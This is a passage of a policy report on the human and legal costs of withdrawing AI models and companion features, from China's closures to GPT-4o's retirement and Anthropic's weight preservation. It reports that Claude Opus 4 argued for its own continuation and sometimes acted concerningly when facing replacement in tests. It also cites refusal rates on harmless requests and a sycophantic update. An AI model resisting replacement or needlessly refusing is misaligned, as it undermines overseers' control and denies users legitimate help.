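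The Chinese rule did not require these closures. The Star's *Beijing edict leaves Chinese with virtual lovers heartbroken* reports that it bans virtual intimacy for under-18s but doesn't outlaw humanlike AI. Adults can still create companions on Maoxiang and MiniMax's Xingye. If the rule had banned such characters, ByteDance could hardly have moved its users from one app to another.

The companies had commercial reasons to go further than the rule required. To keep the characters on Doubao, ByteDance would have had to identify the minors among its hundreds of millions of users, watch the rest for signs of dependence and respond to emergencies. The rule doesn't clearly distinguish ordinary companionship from dependence. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, called the decision a business calculation, since companions carry high risks and bring in little money. The fines are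 small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service.

The burden shifted much as the burden of a tax can. The government imposed the compliance costs on the companies, which could avoid most of them by dropping a feature that earned them little. The users had no close substitute and couldn't avoid their loss as easily. A rule that was strictest about children therefore caused many adults to lose their companions, even though the government had left adults free to keep them.

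### Grief and relief in China

Yan Yongqi, a 19-year-old student, had exchanged 280,000 messages with a virtual boyfriend on Doubao. When ByteDance announced the closure, she said, "I really felt like I couldn’t go on living". *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026) describes Li Linlin, 24, who cried for days and never got to say goodbye. Some users uninstalled the apps in protest, and others campaigned for people to phone the authorities and the companies.

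Other people lost characters who weren't their partners. Tang, the writer, used to pace around her room talking to characters she had invented. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, wasn't very attached to AI, but had relied on it when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age. Like many people in China, Song suspects that the government wants women to have babies instead of virtual boyfriends. The experts Fu interviewed instead cited the suicides in the United States as the reason.

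Some parents were relieved, according to Just Security, because their small children had been using companions heavily. They had reason to worry, since in a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, over 20% tended to depend on AI instead of thinking for themselves, and a similar share preferred talking only to AI over talking to real people. The survey doesn't show that companions caused this, because children who find other people difficult may be more drawn to AI. The parents' relief also doesn't show that their children benefited, although in some families they probably did.

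### Does one minority pay for another?

People who lose an AI companion to a safety measure often argue that they are being harmed to protect somebody else. Most users of a chatbot hardly notice such a measure. A small number are deeply attached to the chatbot and lose a great deal, while a different small number, often children, are spared something terrible. The people protected didn't ask the attached users to bear this loss, and the company didn't offer those users anything in return.

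The argument has some force in China, where adults lost characters because children might have been using the same feature. Tang, who wrote stories, seems to have been at no particular risk. It also has some force for adults who lost Replika's erotic role-play. But these measures may still have been right, because a death is far worse than the loss of a companion.

Putting both sides in dollars gives a rough comparison. In the earlier example, a retirement cost 100,000 devoted users a total of $60 million a year. US government agencies value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million when they evaluate safety rules. At $10 million each, the retirement would have to prevent six deaths a year to justify that loss. That number could be realistic for a model with hundreds of thousands of devoted users, but it isn't obviously right, and nobody outside the company has the data to check.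 The calculation also leaves out nonfatal harms, such as psychosis or a lost job.

The argument depends on the two groups being separate, and often they aren't. Chen, the woman who modelled a Doubao character on her ex-boyfriend, told Sixth Tone that talking to it became an addiction that made her cling to the past and value the character more than her real memories of him. When Doubao closed the feature, she joined a group campaigning for users' rights, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another copy elsewhere. The rule's clause on dependence was written for people like her, but she was also among those who lost most.

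A graduate student surnamed Li is harder to classify. She used to talk to her Doubao character for more than five hours a day, and she says it pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt. A regulator who knew only the hours would probably see dependence. Li and the regulator could both be right if the character helped her at first and she then found it hard to manage without it.

We don't know how often the people protected by a withdrawal are also hurt by it, but there are reasons to expect this to be common. The people most attached to an AI tend to be lonelier than average, and loneliness is itself a risk. Many of the people OpenAI counts as emotionally reliant on ChatGPT would presumably also be hurt if a model were retired. If the overlap is large, whether a lonely person is better off with a risky companion or without it matters more than whether one group should bear harm to protect another.

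Suddenly removing a companion could be more dangerous for some fragile users than keeping it. Yan's remark that she couldn't go on living came after an announcement meant to make users safer. It may have been a figure of speech, and she was still able to talk to a reporter. Still, it fits the probable rise in suicidal language that Do and colleagues found after disruptions. This evidence doesn't show that a closure has caused a death, but a company that withdraws a companion because some users are fragile should expect those users to take the withdrawal badly.

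The Chinese rule partly covers this. It requires providers to set safety requirements for every stage of a service, including its termination, and to reach a guardian or emergency contact when a user is clearly in danger. A provider that takes those duties seriously would watch most closely in the days around a closure, when more of its users are likely to be in crisis.

### Ways to tell the groups apart

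A company can respond to a safety problem without removing the feature for everyone. Each of the narrower measures below takes less away from some users than full removal would, but leaves some of the people at risk unprotected.

| Measure | Who loses by it | Whom it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Close the feature (Qwen) | Everyone who used it | People who move to a less careful app |
| Bar under-18s (Character.AI) | Teenagers, and adults mistaken for them | Adults at risk, and teenagers who pass as adults |
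| Limit daily use (Character.AI before its ban) | Heavy users | People harmed in a few conversations |
| Remind or warn people (China's rule) | Hardly anyone | People who ignore the message |
| Send sensitive conversations to another model (ChatGPT) | People who want comfort from the model they chose | People whose distress the software doesn't detect |

Age checks are the most obvious way to protect children without taking AI companions from adults. Suppose an app has a million users, 100,000 of them under 18, and its check spots 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The app would restrict 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, and miss 10,000 minors. Closing the feature would be much worse for adults, because all 900,000 would lose it. A wrong flag is also much easier to put right, since the adult can appeal.

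Age checks can be weaker in practice. In July 2026, Maoxiang's privacy policy said only that the app "may" require age verification, and a child could end up in its minor mode just by saying they were a minor. China's national identity system should make checking easy, but children can register with an adult's number. The minor mode leaves only four characters, three teachers and a homework helper, so children have a strong reason to avoid it.

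Age is also only a rough guide to who is in danger. Three of the five people whose deaths the lawyers' motion described were adults. The legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) criticise China's rule because it sorts vulnerable people by a single standard, and they want regulators to consider mental state as well.

Taking the companion away only from users in danger would be fairer, but it is much harder to do accurately because such people are rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 of the app's million users is in serious danger, and the software finds 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 800 people and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 7% of those flagged would be in danger. That is acceptable for sending a kind message and a telephone number, but it is a poor basis for taking away someone's companion.

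Time limits avoid having to judge anyone's mental state, and they reduce use gradually. They affect people who talk to an AI for hours a day, who are the most likely to be dependent on it. But dependence isn't the only danger. Mathias Habib's father says that a few conversations over three months changed Mathias's mind about life. A limit of two hours a day might never have affected him. OpenAI says teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, which suggests that a two-hour limit would do nothing for most of them.

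A gradual withdrawal leaves at-risk people exposed until it ends. Character.AI accepted that risk to its teenage users for about a month. If a model is encouraging people to harm themselves, a month is too long, and the company should change that behaviour at once, even if the rest of the model stays for longer.

Withdrawing a model or feature for safety hurts users least when the company acts early. OpenAI reversed its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, when hardly anyone had grown attached to it. But GPT-4o itself had been the default for more than a year when OpenAI first removed it, and some Doubao users had been talking to their characters for two years. By then, any quick way to protect people would also hurt many of them.

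## Can users make the company bear the cost?

When a company withdraws a model, the people who relied on it bear the loss unless they can pass some of it back to the company. They can cancel their subscriptions, protest, use consumer law or sue, but so far none of these has cost a company much.

### What it costs to leave

Cancelling hurts the company but does little for the user. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a chatbot that is worth $70 a month to them. If the company replaces the model with one worth $30 to them, they still get more than they pay for, so they stay and bear the loss. If the new model is worth only $15, they cancel. That leaves them $50 a month worse off than before the change. Staying would have left them $55 worse off, so cancelling saves them only $5 a month.

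Users could recover more of the loss by moving to a rival, but that takes time and effort, which economists count as switching costs. These are close to zero for someone who asks a chatbot an occasional question, but they grow with use. In *Saving My AI Boyfriend*, O'Farrell interviewed a woman who goes by Rae, whose ChatGPT companion, Barry, handled her family's meals, budget and trips. When Barry planned a drive, the route included the only restaurant chain where her autistic son will eat. A rival chatbot could plan the same drive, but only after Rae had told it everything Barry already had on record. Rae built a new platform to keep Barry, which few people could do.

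Users can transfer facts to a new model more easily than habits. Someone who has learned how to phrase requests for one model may have to learn again for another. A person who believes that their companion exists only on GPT-4o will not accept a rival model at any price.

Letting users export their data reduces some of these harms. Wu cites a 2016 article in which Engels argued that customers who can't take their data with them have less bargaining power when a service changes. An export would have helped Rae because much of what she valued was in the chat history, but it can't preserve a model's way of writing.

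### How many people left

On 10 February 2026, three days before OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, #keep4o (2026) threatened a "Global Cancellation Strike" unless the company restored the model, released its weights and apologised. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that some people posted screenshots of their cancelled subscriptions. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people cancelled that month or in August 2025.

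Even a well-supported strike would have cost OpenAI little. #keep4o claimed that hundreds of thousands of subscribers relied on the model. If 200,000 of them had stopped paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $48 million a year in revenue but saved the cost of serving them. By the campaign's account, the company lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025.

Some subscribers left before OpenAI retired GPT-4o. The survey by Duchesne and Xu, which closed before the retirement, included former users. According to #Keep4o Community, 97% of them said that a reason they left was that OpenAI sent some conversations to other models, and 80% said it was the main one. The sample was self-selected, so it can't show how common such departures were, but it suggests that GPT-4o lost some of its most devoted users while it was still available.

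### Why protest worked in 2025 and failed in 2026

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit can weaken voice, because the customers who care most may leave first and stop complaining. The subscribers who quit over the routing helped OpenAI's case, because their leaving lowered the usage share that the company later cited.

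Lai argues that the #keep4o protesters spoke out because they couldn't leave, partly because ChatGPT was central to their work or studies. In Wu's much larger collection of posts, only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives or ways to move, which fits this account. But a company has less reason to listen to customers it knows won't leave, which may be why the largest protest, in February 2026, changed nothing.

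The protesters of August 2025 were in a stronger position. Many of them had no attachment to GPT-4o and could have taken their money to a rival. OpenAI could also bring the model back easily, because it had been serving it to a huge number of people days earlier.

By early 2026 most users had moved to newer models. Families had also begun suing OpenAI over deaths, which gave the company a reason to retire GPT-4o, although it never gave the lawsuits as a reason. It is a guess that these factors influenced OpenAI's private decision, but they explain the two outcomes better than the number of posts does.

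When Sam Altman brought GPT-4o back, he said OpenAI would watch how much people used it before deciding how long to keep old models, according to 量子位. The model's future therefore depended on usage, which OpenAI itself could reduce. The protesters won a delay of about six months, worth about $300 to the devoted user in the earlier example, who loses $50 a month without the model. The users who objected to losing Standard Voice in September 2025 gained 15 months.

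Since then, according to 量子位, the campaign has gone from asking OpenAI to bring the model back, to asking it to publish the weights, to asking it at least not to delete them. Nearly 24,000 people have signed the old petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but a February petition to release its weights for research had only 472 signatures by October. On 28 February about 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with several hundred paper cranes. OpenAI has not responded to any of this.

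### What the contract allows

Users accept a company's terms before they start, and those terms usually let it change the service. The terms of use that OpenAI introduced in December 2024 for users outside Europe let it discontinue its services if it gave notice and refunded any prepaid, unused part. These conditions help someone whose whole service closes, but probably not a subscriber who still has ChatGPT with a different model. The same terms capped OpenAI's liability at $100 or the user's last 12 months of payments, whichever was higher. For someone paying $20 a month, the cap is $240, less than the $600 a year that the devoted user loses.

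A public promise could give subscribers a better argument. The #keep4o campaign points out that Altman promised "plenty of advance notice" in August 2025 and said in an October livestream that OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o. The August statement was a commitment, and people can reasonably doubt that 15 days' notice was plenty. The October statement described OpenAI's intentions at the time and may have been true. The campaign accuses the company of deceiving subscribers to keep them paying over the holidays, but its evidence shows only that OpenAI's position changed within three months.

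Terms can also make it hard to sue. ConductAtlas, which summarises such documents, says that users of the AI search service Perplexity must bring any claim individually unless they opt out in writing within 30 days of opening an account. Few people will hire a lawyer to recover $240, and new users can hardly know in their first month whether they will want to sue over a change two years later.

### The EU's rule on changing a digital service

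Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) is the closest thing to a law on retired models. It applies when a company supplies a digital service to consumers over a period and changes it more than is needed to keep it up to the agreed standard.

| Condition for making the change | GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| The contract allows it and gives a valid reason | Depends on the terms; the preamble accepts important operational reasons |
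| The consumer pays nothing extra | Met if the subscription price stayed the same |
| The company explains the change clearly | Probably met by the announcement on 29 January |
| If the harm is more than minor, the company tells the consumer reasonably far ahead, in a form they can keep, and mentions their right to leave | Doubtful if, as #Keep4o Community says, OpenAI posted a notice online and didn't contact users directly |

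The directive doesn't specify how many days count as "reasonably" far ahead. If a change does more than minor harm to a consumer's access or use, they can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. GPT-4o's subscribers therefore had until about 15 March 2026.

Consumers lose this right if the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still meets the agreed standard. OpenAI would have had a good defence in August 2025, since it gave GPT-4o back to subscribers within days. But the next month it began routing sensitive conversations to other models, so a subscriber could argue that they no longer had the old version. The exception would not apply if OpenAI charged extra for GPT-4o, as some campaigners have proposed.

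### How far the rule would help

A subscriber would first have to show that the harm was more than minor. According to the preamble, this should be judged objectively, based on the nature of the service and what is normal for similar services. That test is poorly suited to grief over a change in an AI companion's voice.

Evidence about a model's functions is better suited to a consumer complaint. #keep4o's *EU / EEA Consumer Complaint Guide* (2026) cites a test in which the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 4% with GPT-4o to 17.7% with GPT-5.2. Software scored the responses. Tests of this kind often use requests that are likely to trigger a refusal, so the difference in everyday use may be smaller. A clearer case may arise on 11 December 2026, when OpenAI ends Advanced Voice. If GPT-Live still has no live video by then, a blind subscriber will have lost that function,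 and anyone will be able to check that it is gone.

Even a monthly subscriber who won would get little. Someone who paid €20 on 1 February and left on the 13th could recover about €11. A person who had paid for a whole year would get back much more, while a free user has no payment to recover. People who leave can also ask for the content they created, which might help them rebuild a companion, though it is unclear whether that includes the model's replies. ECC Finland's *Digital content and services* explains that the directive leaves compensation for harm to national law, so compensation may differ between countries. Article 19 protects only consumers, so businesses cannot rely on it.

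The template letter in the campaign's complaint guide demands either access to GPT-4o or a partial refund, which is more than Article 19 offers. The article lets consumers end their contract but gives them no right to get the old model back. The guide also omits the 30-day limit, which ran out in the month the campaign published the guide.

The guide tells subscribers in 29 countries to complain to OpenAI first, wait two or three weeks, and then go to their national European Consumer Centre, a free service for cross-border disputes. The case would usually involve the Irish centre, because OpenAI's European contracts are with its Irish company. OpenAI can decline mediation, but the complaint still creates a formal record.

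No court or regulator appears to have decided how Article 19 applies to a retired chat model. *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader* (2021), in the Portuguese law journal *Revista Electrónica de Direito*, discusses what counts as a modification, a question that was still open at the time. Removing one model from a menu of several probably counts, because the service changes but doesn't end.

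### The United Kingdom and the United States

The United Kingdom left the EU before the directive took effect. Under its Consumer Rights Act 2015, a company can change digital content if the new version is still of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. A court can strike out a term that lets a company change a product's features without a valid reason. But the Act gives consumers no equivalent of the 30-day right to leave, so a subscriber whose new model is good by ordinary standards would struggle to object. According to Tech Times UK's *Grok Sued for $100 Million Over 9-Step Subscription Cancelation* (2026), British regulators are preparing stricter rules for recurring contracts, which may make subscriptions easier to cancel but won't keep an old model available.

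The United States has no general federal rule like Article 19. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive or unfair business practices, and states have their own consumer laws. Some states have also passed laws on companion chatbots, but New York's and California's cover safety and disclosure. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, makes operators regularly remind users that they aren't talking to a human. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, adds protections for minors and lets an injured user claim at least $1,000 for each violation. Neither law requires a company to give notice before it changes or closes a companion, or to help users save one. Closing a companion doesn't violate SB 243, so a Californian who loses one can't claim the $1,000. China's rule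 on humanlike AI does at least require companies to tell users about a closure.

### Lawsuits over what subscribers paid for

Nobody appears to have sued OpenAI over the removal of GPT-4o itself. The nearest cases are about subscriptions that shrank.

In June 2026 two users filed a proposed class action against Perplexity. They allege that the company cut its service "dramatically" partway through fixed-term subscriptions without telling anyone (Konnath, 2026, *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*). They also allege that it secretly sent subscribers' questions to less capable models (Daily Journal, *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits*).

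That second allegation resembles the complaint about GPT-4o's router. If the plaintiffs win on it, ChatGPT subscribers may have a similar argument, but it would be harder to make because OpenAI announced its routing in advance and sent sensitive conversations to models it considered better suited to them.

Anthropic faces two comparable suits. PYMNTS's *Claude Max Customer Sues Anthropic Over Usage Limits* describes one by Karl Kahn, a customer in Washington, DC. The $100-a-month Max plan promised five times the usage of the cheaper Pro plan, and the $200 plan promised 20 times. Kahn alleges that the limits were hard to understand and changed without clear notice.

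Isabelo Pascual alleges in a lawsuit that Anthropic charged full price for worse service in spring 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026). Limits ran out faster at busy times, and Anthropic acknowledged technical faults that weakened the reasoning of its programming tool. Anthropic reset users' limits and then raised them in May, so it had borne some of the cost before anyone went to court.

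These cases are easier to bring than one about GPT-4o because the plaintiffs can compare what they received with a stated price or amount. A court can measure whether subscribers got "five times the usage", but OpenAI never promised them a particular tone of voice. None of the three suits appears to have produced a ruling on whether the company broke the law.

Another case shows that a company's terms don't always keep users out of court. A customer who paid $30 a month for SuperGrok, a chatbot subscription from Elon Musk's company xAI, sued over its nine-step cancellation process. xAI tried to move the case to private arbitration. Tech Times UK reports that a California judge refused in October 2026 because the customer hadn't had clear enough notice of the arbitration terms. The judge didn't decide whether the subscription practices were lawful.

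### Appeals to governments and the UN

The #keep4o campaign also urged the Federal Trade Commission and the US Senate's banking committee to investigate whether OpenAI had misled subscribers and deliberately made older models worse. Duchesne and Xu wrote complaints for the justice departments of the two states where OpenAI is based and incorporated. None of these bodies appears to have acted on the complaints.

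Officials are under more pressure from people who consider GPT-4o dangerous than from people who want it back. Besides the lawsuits by eight states in October 2026, Bernard and Hendrix describe five new complaints against OpenAI by private plaintiffs. An official who ordered the company to bring GPT-4o back would be restoring a model that other officials and bereaved families describe as dangerous.

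The campaign also made a written submission to the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July 2026. In *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user says the submission criticised sudden and opaque model retirements for harming trust and access. The user adds that AI policy favours people with credentials and institutions behind them, so those directly affected have little say. The organisers received roughly 1,600 written contributions, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The dialogue can't order a company to do anything.

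The post's author wanted Google to learn from the GPT-4o dispute and keep Gemini 2.5 Pro online. Someone replied that the official feedback form would be a more direct way to reach the team making the decision.

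## What notice and continuity do companies promise, and what has been proposed?

On 18 September 2026, Google closed its Gemini 2.5 models to new users but said that they were "not deprecated" and would stay available "until further notice". On 2 November, 45 days later, it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro customers 29 days' notice that it would send their requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash instead, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's announcements.

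Google had kept to its published dates. Its *Gemini deprecations* had listed June 2026 as the earliest shutdown date, and Google Cloud had told its customers that it wouldn't retire the model before 16 October. Customers can count on having a model until its earliest shutdown date, but after that they can lose it at short notice.

### What the written policies promise

Companies make most of their promises about model retirement to developers. The table gives the terms that the main providers published in 2026. The last row shows what the companion app Soulmate did when it closed in 2023.

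| Service | Minimum notice | Versions that stay fixed | Access after retirement | Data export or refund | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 6 months; 3 for specialised and image models; about 2 weeks for previews | Dated snapshots | Some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| ChatGPT | None stated | None | None for individuals | Chats move to a newer model; refund if the whole service ends | Not mentioned |
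| Anthropic API | 60 days | Dated names, up to the 4.5 models | Claude Opus 3 only | Not mentioned | Kept for at least the company's lifetime |
| Gemini API | None stated; some models have an earliest date | None; Google can redirect a name to a newer model | None | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft | Date set at launch, 18 months ahead; email 60 days before | Yes, for finished models | About a year longer for some fine-tuned versions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
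| AWS | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | Names that include a version | Only by private arrangement with the provider | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Soulmate (2023) | About a week | None | None | None | Unknown |

OpenAI's promise of at least six months' notice is recent. In late 2025 OpenAI listed shutdown dates for developers without promising any minimum notice. The promise has since shrunk slightly. In August 2026, according to OpenAI, a shorter three-month notice period covered only specialised versions of a model, such as those for programming, but by November OpenAI had extended it to image models. On 10 November the company gave users of one image model three months' notice, after giving users of earlier image models six.

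OpenAI guarantees ChatGPT subscribers no minimum notice. In January 2026 it promised only to "always be clear about what's changing and when". OpenAI says administrators at companies and universities can switch on some older models for a limited period, but individual subscribers can't.

Microsoft announces a model's retirement date when it launches the model, but names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before it retires the old one. It says that if it chose earlier, a better model might have come out by the time customers had to switch.

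According to its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, AWS keeps models launched before 7 September 2026 available for at least 12 months and gives at least six months' warning before retiring them. For newer models, the warning is either six months or 45 days, and customers have to check each model's information card to find out which. AWS also says that customers who don't use an outgoing model for 15 days may lose access early, which could easily happen to a researcher who runs the same test once a month.

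The six-month rule has exceptions too. AWS gave customers in Mumbai, Seoul and Singapore only 34 days' notice before ending Claude 3 Haiku there on 13 November 2026, while American customers had 184 days. But the customers in Asia kept the model two months longer, so many of them probably expected to lose it.

Companion apps offer the least notice and continuity. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that no major companion platform had designed an ending for its users, who typically got abrupt silence, an unexpected change or a standard corporate announcement.

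### How long models last

The providers' tables show how these policies work in practice. The figures below for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are measured from the date in each model's name, which can be a few days before its release.

| Model and service | How long it lasted | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, OpenAI API | 40 months | 184 days |
| GPT-4o, OpenAI API (November 2024 version, due to end 14 January 2027) | 26 months | 92 days |
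| Claude Haiku 3, Anthropic API | 25 months | 60 days |
| Claude Opus 3, Anthropic API | 22 months | 189 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini API | 17 months | 29 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4, AWS | 17 months | 183 days |
| GPT-5, OpenAI API (due to end 11 December 2026) | 16 months | 183 days |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini API | 16 months | 103 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic API | 14 months | 61 days |
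| Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic API | 13 months | 62 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic API | 12 months | 61 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini API | 5 months | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini API (due to end 15 December 2026) | 9 weeks | 14 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini API | 8 weeks | None |

How much notice customers get can depend on which company they buy from. Anthropic and AWS both made the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4 official on 14 April 2026. Anthropic's direct customers had 62 days to move and AWS's had 183, though AWS's rules let Anthropic raise the price for the second half of the 183 days.

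Anthropic used to give much longer notice than it promised. In January 2025 it gave users of Claude 2 and Claude Sonnet 3 six months, and that June it gave users of Claude Opus 3 slightly more. But for all six retirements it has announced since December 2025, it has given 60 to 62 days, which is about the minimum it promises.

Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash on the day it announced the change, and redirected requests to newer models. Redirecting keeps many customers' software running, but the answers may differ in quality, speed and price. Google warned users of Gemini 4 Argon that its replacement can use more tokens on complex tasks, which would make those answers slower and more expensive. It also told users of Gemini 2.5 Pro that the new model no longer accepts some settings, so parts of their software may fail.

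Frequent retirements also take up more of a firm's time. Suppose each one takes a small firm three weeks of work, as in the invented case of Tenantline. If each model lasts 14 months, the firm spends about 5% of its time on migration. If each lasts nine weeks, as Gemini 4 Argon will have, that rises to a third.

### What happened to OpenAI's assurances about GPT-4o

When OpenAI first removed GPT-4o in August 2025, the developer and blogger Simon Willison wondered whether it might give ChatGPT users a deprecation period. OpenAI went further and brought the model back for subscribers. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026), Sam Altman assured them of ample notice if the company ever decided to retire it.

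Subscribers got 15 days' notice, which looks short beside the notice OpenAI gave for other retirements in the same week of February 2026. It had told ChatGPT users in November that it would retire GPT-5 in three months, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). Developers got 91 days' notice before they lost "chatgpt-4o-latest", the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT had used.

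VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* noted that the announcement to developers raised questions about how long GPT-4o would remain in ChatGPT. If OpenAI had told subscribers on the same day, they would have had almost three months' notice. OpenAI could reply that everyone had known since August that the model would eventually be retired, but people can't plan around a retirement with no date, and some will hope it never happens.

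The disputes continued after GPT-4o left the app. In *GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT without advance notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, subscribers reported that the model vanished from their menus on 10 June 2026. OpenAI had promised Plus and Pro users on a help page that they would have access to it for 90 days after GPT-5.5 arrived, and only 48 had passed. The disappearance may have been a fault, since OpenAI was changing the menu that day. Nobody from the company explained it in the thread. The person who started the thread wanted clear warning, "even if it is just 24 hours", so that people could finish their conversations and save what they needed, but wasn't asking OpenAI to keep old models forever.

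OpenAI promises developers in writing that it will give six months' notice before shutting down a model in general use, but it gave those using GPT-4o only 92 days. On 14 October 2026 it told them that the last versions of GPT-4o, along with GPT-4.1, would shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI can shorten the notice period for safety or compliance reasons, but it gives neither reason for this shutdown in its list of deprecations. In one thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained about a shutdown "without required notice". In other threads, users asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until it had "a genuine behavioral replacement", and to keep an old text-to-speech model because "familiar voices matter".

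### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic has gone furthest towards preserving old models, although it promises developers less notice than OpenAI does. In November 2025 it committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases or uses heavily internally for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it, store the transcripts with the weights, and record any preferences it expresses about future models, though it did not promise to act on them.

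Anthropic gave four reasons for taking retirement more seriously. Some users value a particular model, and some researchers want to study it. The third reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model with different values. It usually used ethical means, but when the scenario left it none, it sometimes behaved in ways that Anthropic found concerning. The company hopes that models will react less badly if retirement is less final. The fourth reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that retirement might harm the models themselves.

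Anthropic tried out the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers were broadly neutral about its retirement and included requests to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to a model facing retirement. Anthropic wrote a standard interview procedure and published a trial support page with advice for those users.

### What happened to Claude Opus 3

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Anthropic kept the model available to all paid Claude subscribers and to developers who asked for it. Anthropic also gave it a newsletter, because in its interview the model had expressed interest in sharing its "musings" outside conversations with users. Anthropic planned to post weekly essays for at least three months.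 Staff would review the essays but not edit them, and would need a strong reason to block one.

Continued access matters more to users than the newsletter, which got more attention. Subscribers who loved Claude Opus 3 kept it at no extra cost and didn't have to rebuild anything. Researchers can also request the original model instead of relying on saved answers. Free users did not get continued access, as happened with GPT-4o.

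Anthropic chose Claude Opus 3 because many people inside and outside the company were fond of it and found it interesting to study. It made no promise to do the same for other models, and still says only that it hopes to make past models available again "at some point". A less popular model may have fewer devoted users, but each of them could lose just as much.

### Whether retirement can harm the model itself

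Retirement can harm AI models only if they have experiences or interests, and nobody knows for certain whether they do. If they don't, only people bear the losses. Anthropic says it is uncertain about the moral status of its models and wants to take precautions that require few resources in the meantime.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* quotes Willison calling two of the four reasons "bizarre science fiction". Willison pointed out that today's models don't learn from their conversations, and that companies start and stop copies of them a billion times a day. If ending a copy were a serious harm, it would happen constantly, whether or not anyone retired the model. He still fully supported archiving the weights, but not because a model might want to preserve itself.

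Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replies that most of the case doesn't depend on models having feelings. He argues that future models will learn from public records how companies treated earlier ones and may behave accordingly, so a company that keeps its word to old models has a better chance of cooperation from new ones.

In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom rejects that argument. He says that if people adopt a policy because an AI might become dangerous without it, they should never have deployed the AI. He takes the possibility of harm to the model more seriously and favours some precaution.

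Haggstrom is right that goodwill is a poor safeguard against a dangerous system, but Anthropic presents its promise to store model weights as one measure alongside training. The evidence for the promise is a weaker point, since the tests showed that some models resist replacement in invented scenarios but not that the promise makes them resist less.

The interviews are also largely inconclusive. People who talked to Claude Sonnet 3.6 outside the company told Mowshowitz's readers that it had reacted to the news with shock, pain or fear, and they doubted the neutral answers it gave Anthropic. Some wanted outsiders to conduct a share of the interviews. But a model adapts to whoever is talking to it, so someone who expects grief may well elicit it. Mowshowitz doubted that either set of answers was the "real" one and suggested collecting many conversations of different kinds. Anthropic also says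 that the context and a model's confidence in the company can bias the model's responses.

Even if models do have interests, it isn't clear which ones storing their weights would protect. Storage would serve an interest in not being destroyed, but not an interest in continuing to talk to people.

### What stored weights are worth

Mowshowitz called Anthropic's commitments "excellent first steps", better than anything he had seen from other AI companies. But the promise to keep the weights lasts only as long as Anthropic does, so he suggested that the company arrange for someone else to take them over if it closes. Above all, he wanted some form of continued access, because storing the weights helps users no more than deleting them would until the company runs the model again.

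Keeping the promise costs Anthropic little. Even the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the open model that needs at least ten graphics cards to run, would fit on an ordinary hard drive, taking up 3.2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Anthropic calls the step "small and low-cost".

Storing a model is still worthwhile, because a company that deletes it can't later restore it for a court case, sell access to it or let a scientist check an old result.

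Haggstrom thinks storing weights can be too risky. Companies often discover what a model can do months after releasing it. If a model turned out to be able to help build biological weapons, a company that had promised to keep its weights would be holding something that criminals might steal or an AI might copy elsewhere. He thinks this is plausible enough that Anthropic shouldn't have made the promise. A reader of his post proposed a compromise in which the company would move the weights to a secure site with no network connection, let safety researchers study them there, and delete them on a fixed date. This would be a sensible exception for a very dangerous model, but it is much harder to see it applying to most retired models, which are weaker than their replacements.

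### What it costs to keep an old model running

Mowshowitz divides the cost of running an old model into two parts. Engineers have to keep it working with the company's changing systems, and chips have to be ready whenever somebody sends a message. Neither cost falls much when users leave. He says he can't estimate the total to within a factor of ten, and the companies haven't published it.

A simple formula shows why the number of users matters so much:

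cost per user per month = F/N + c

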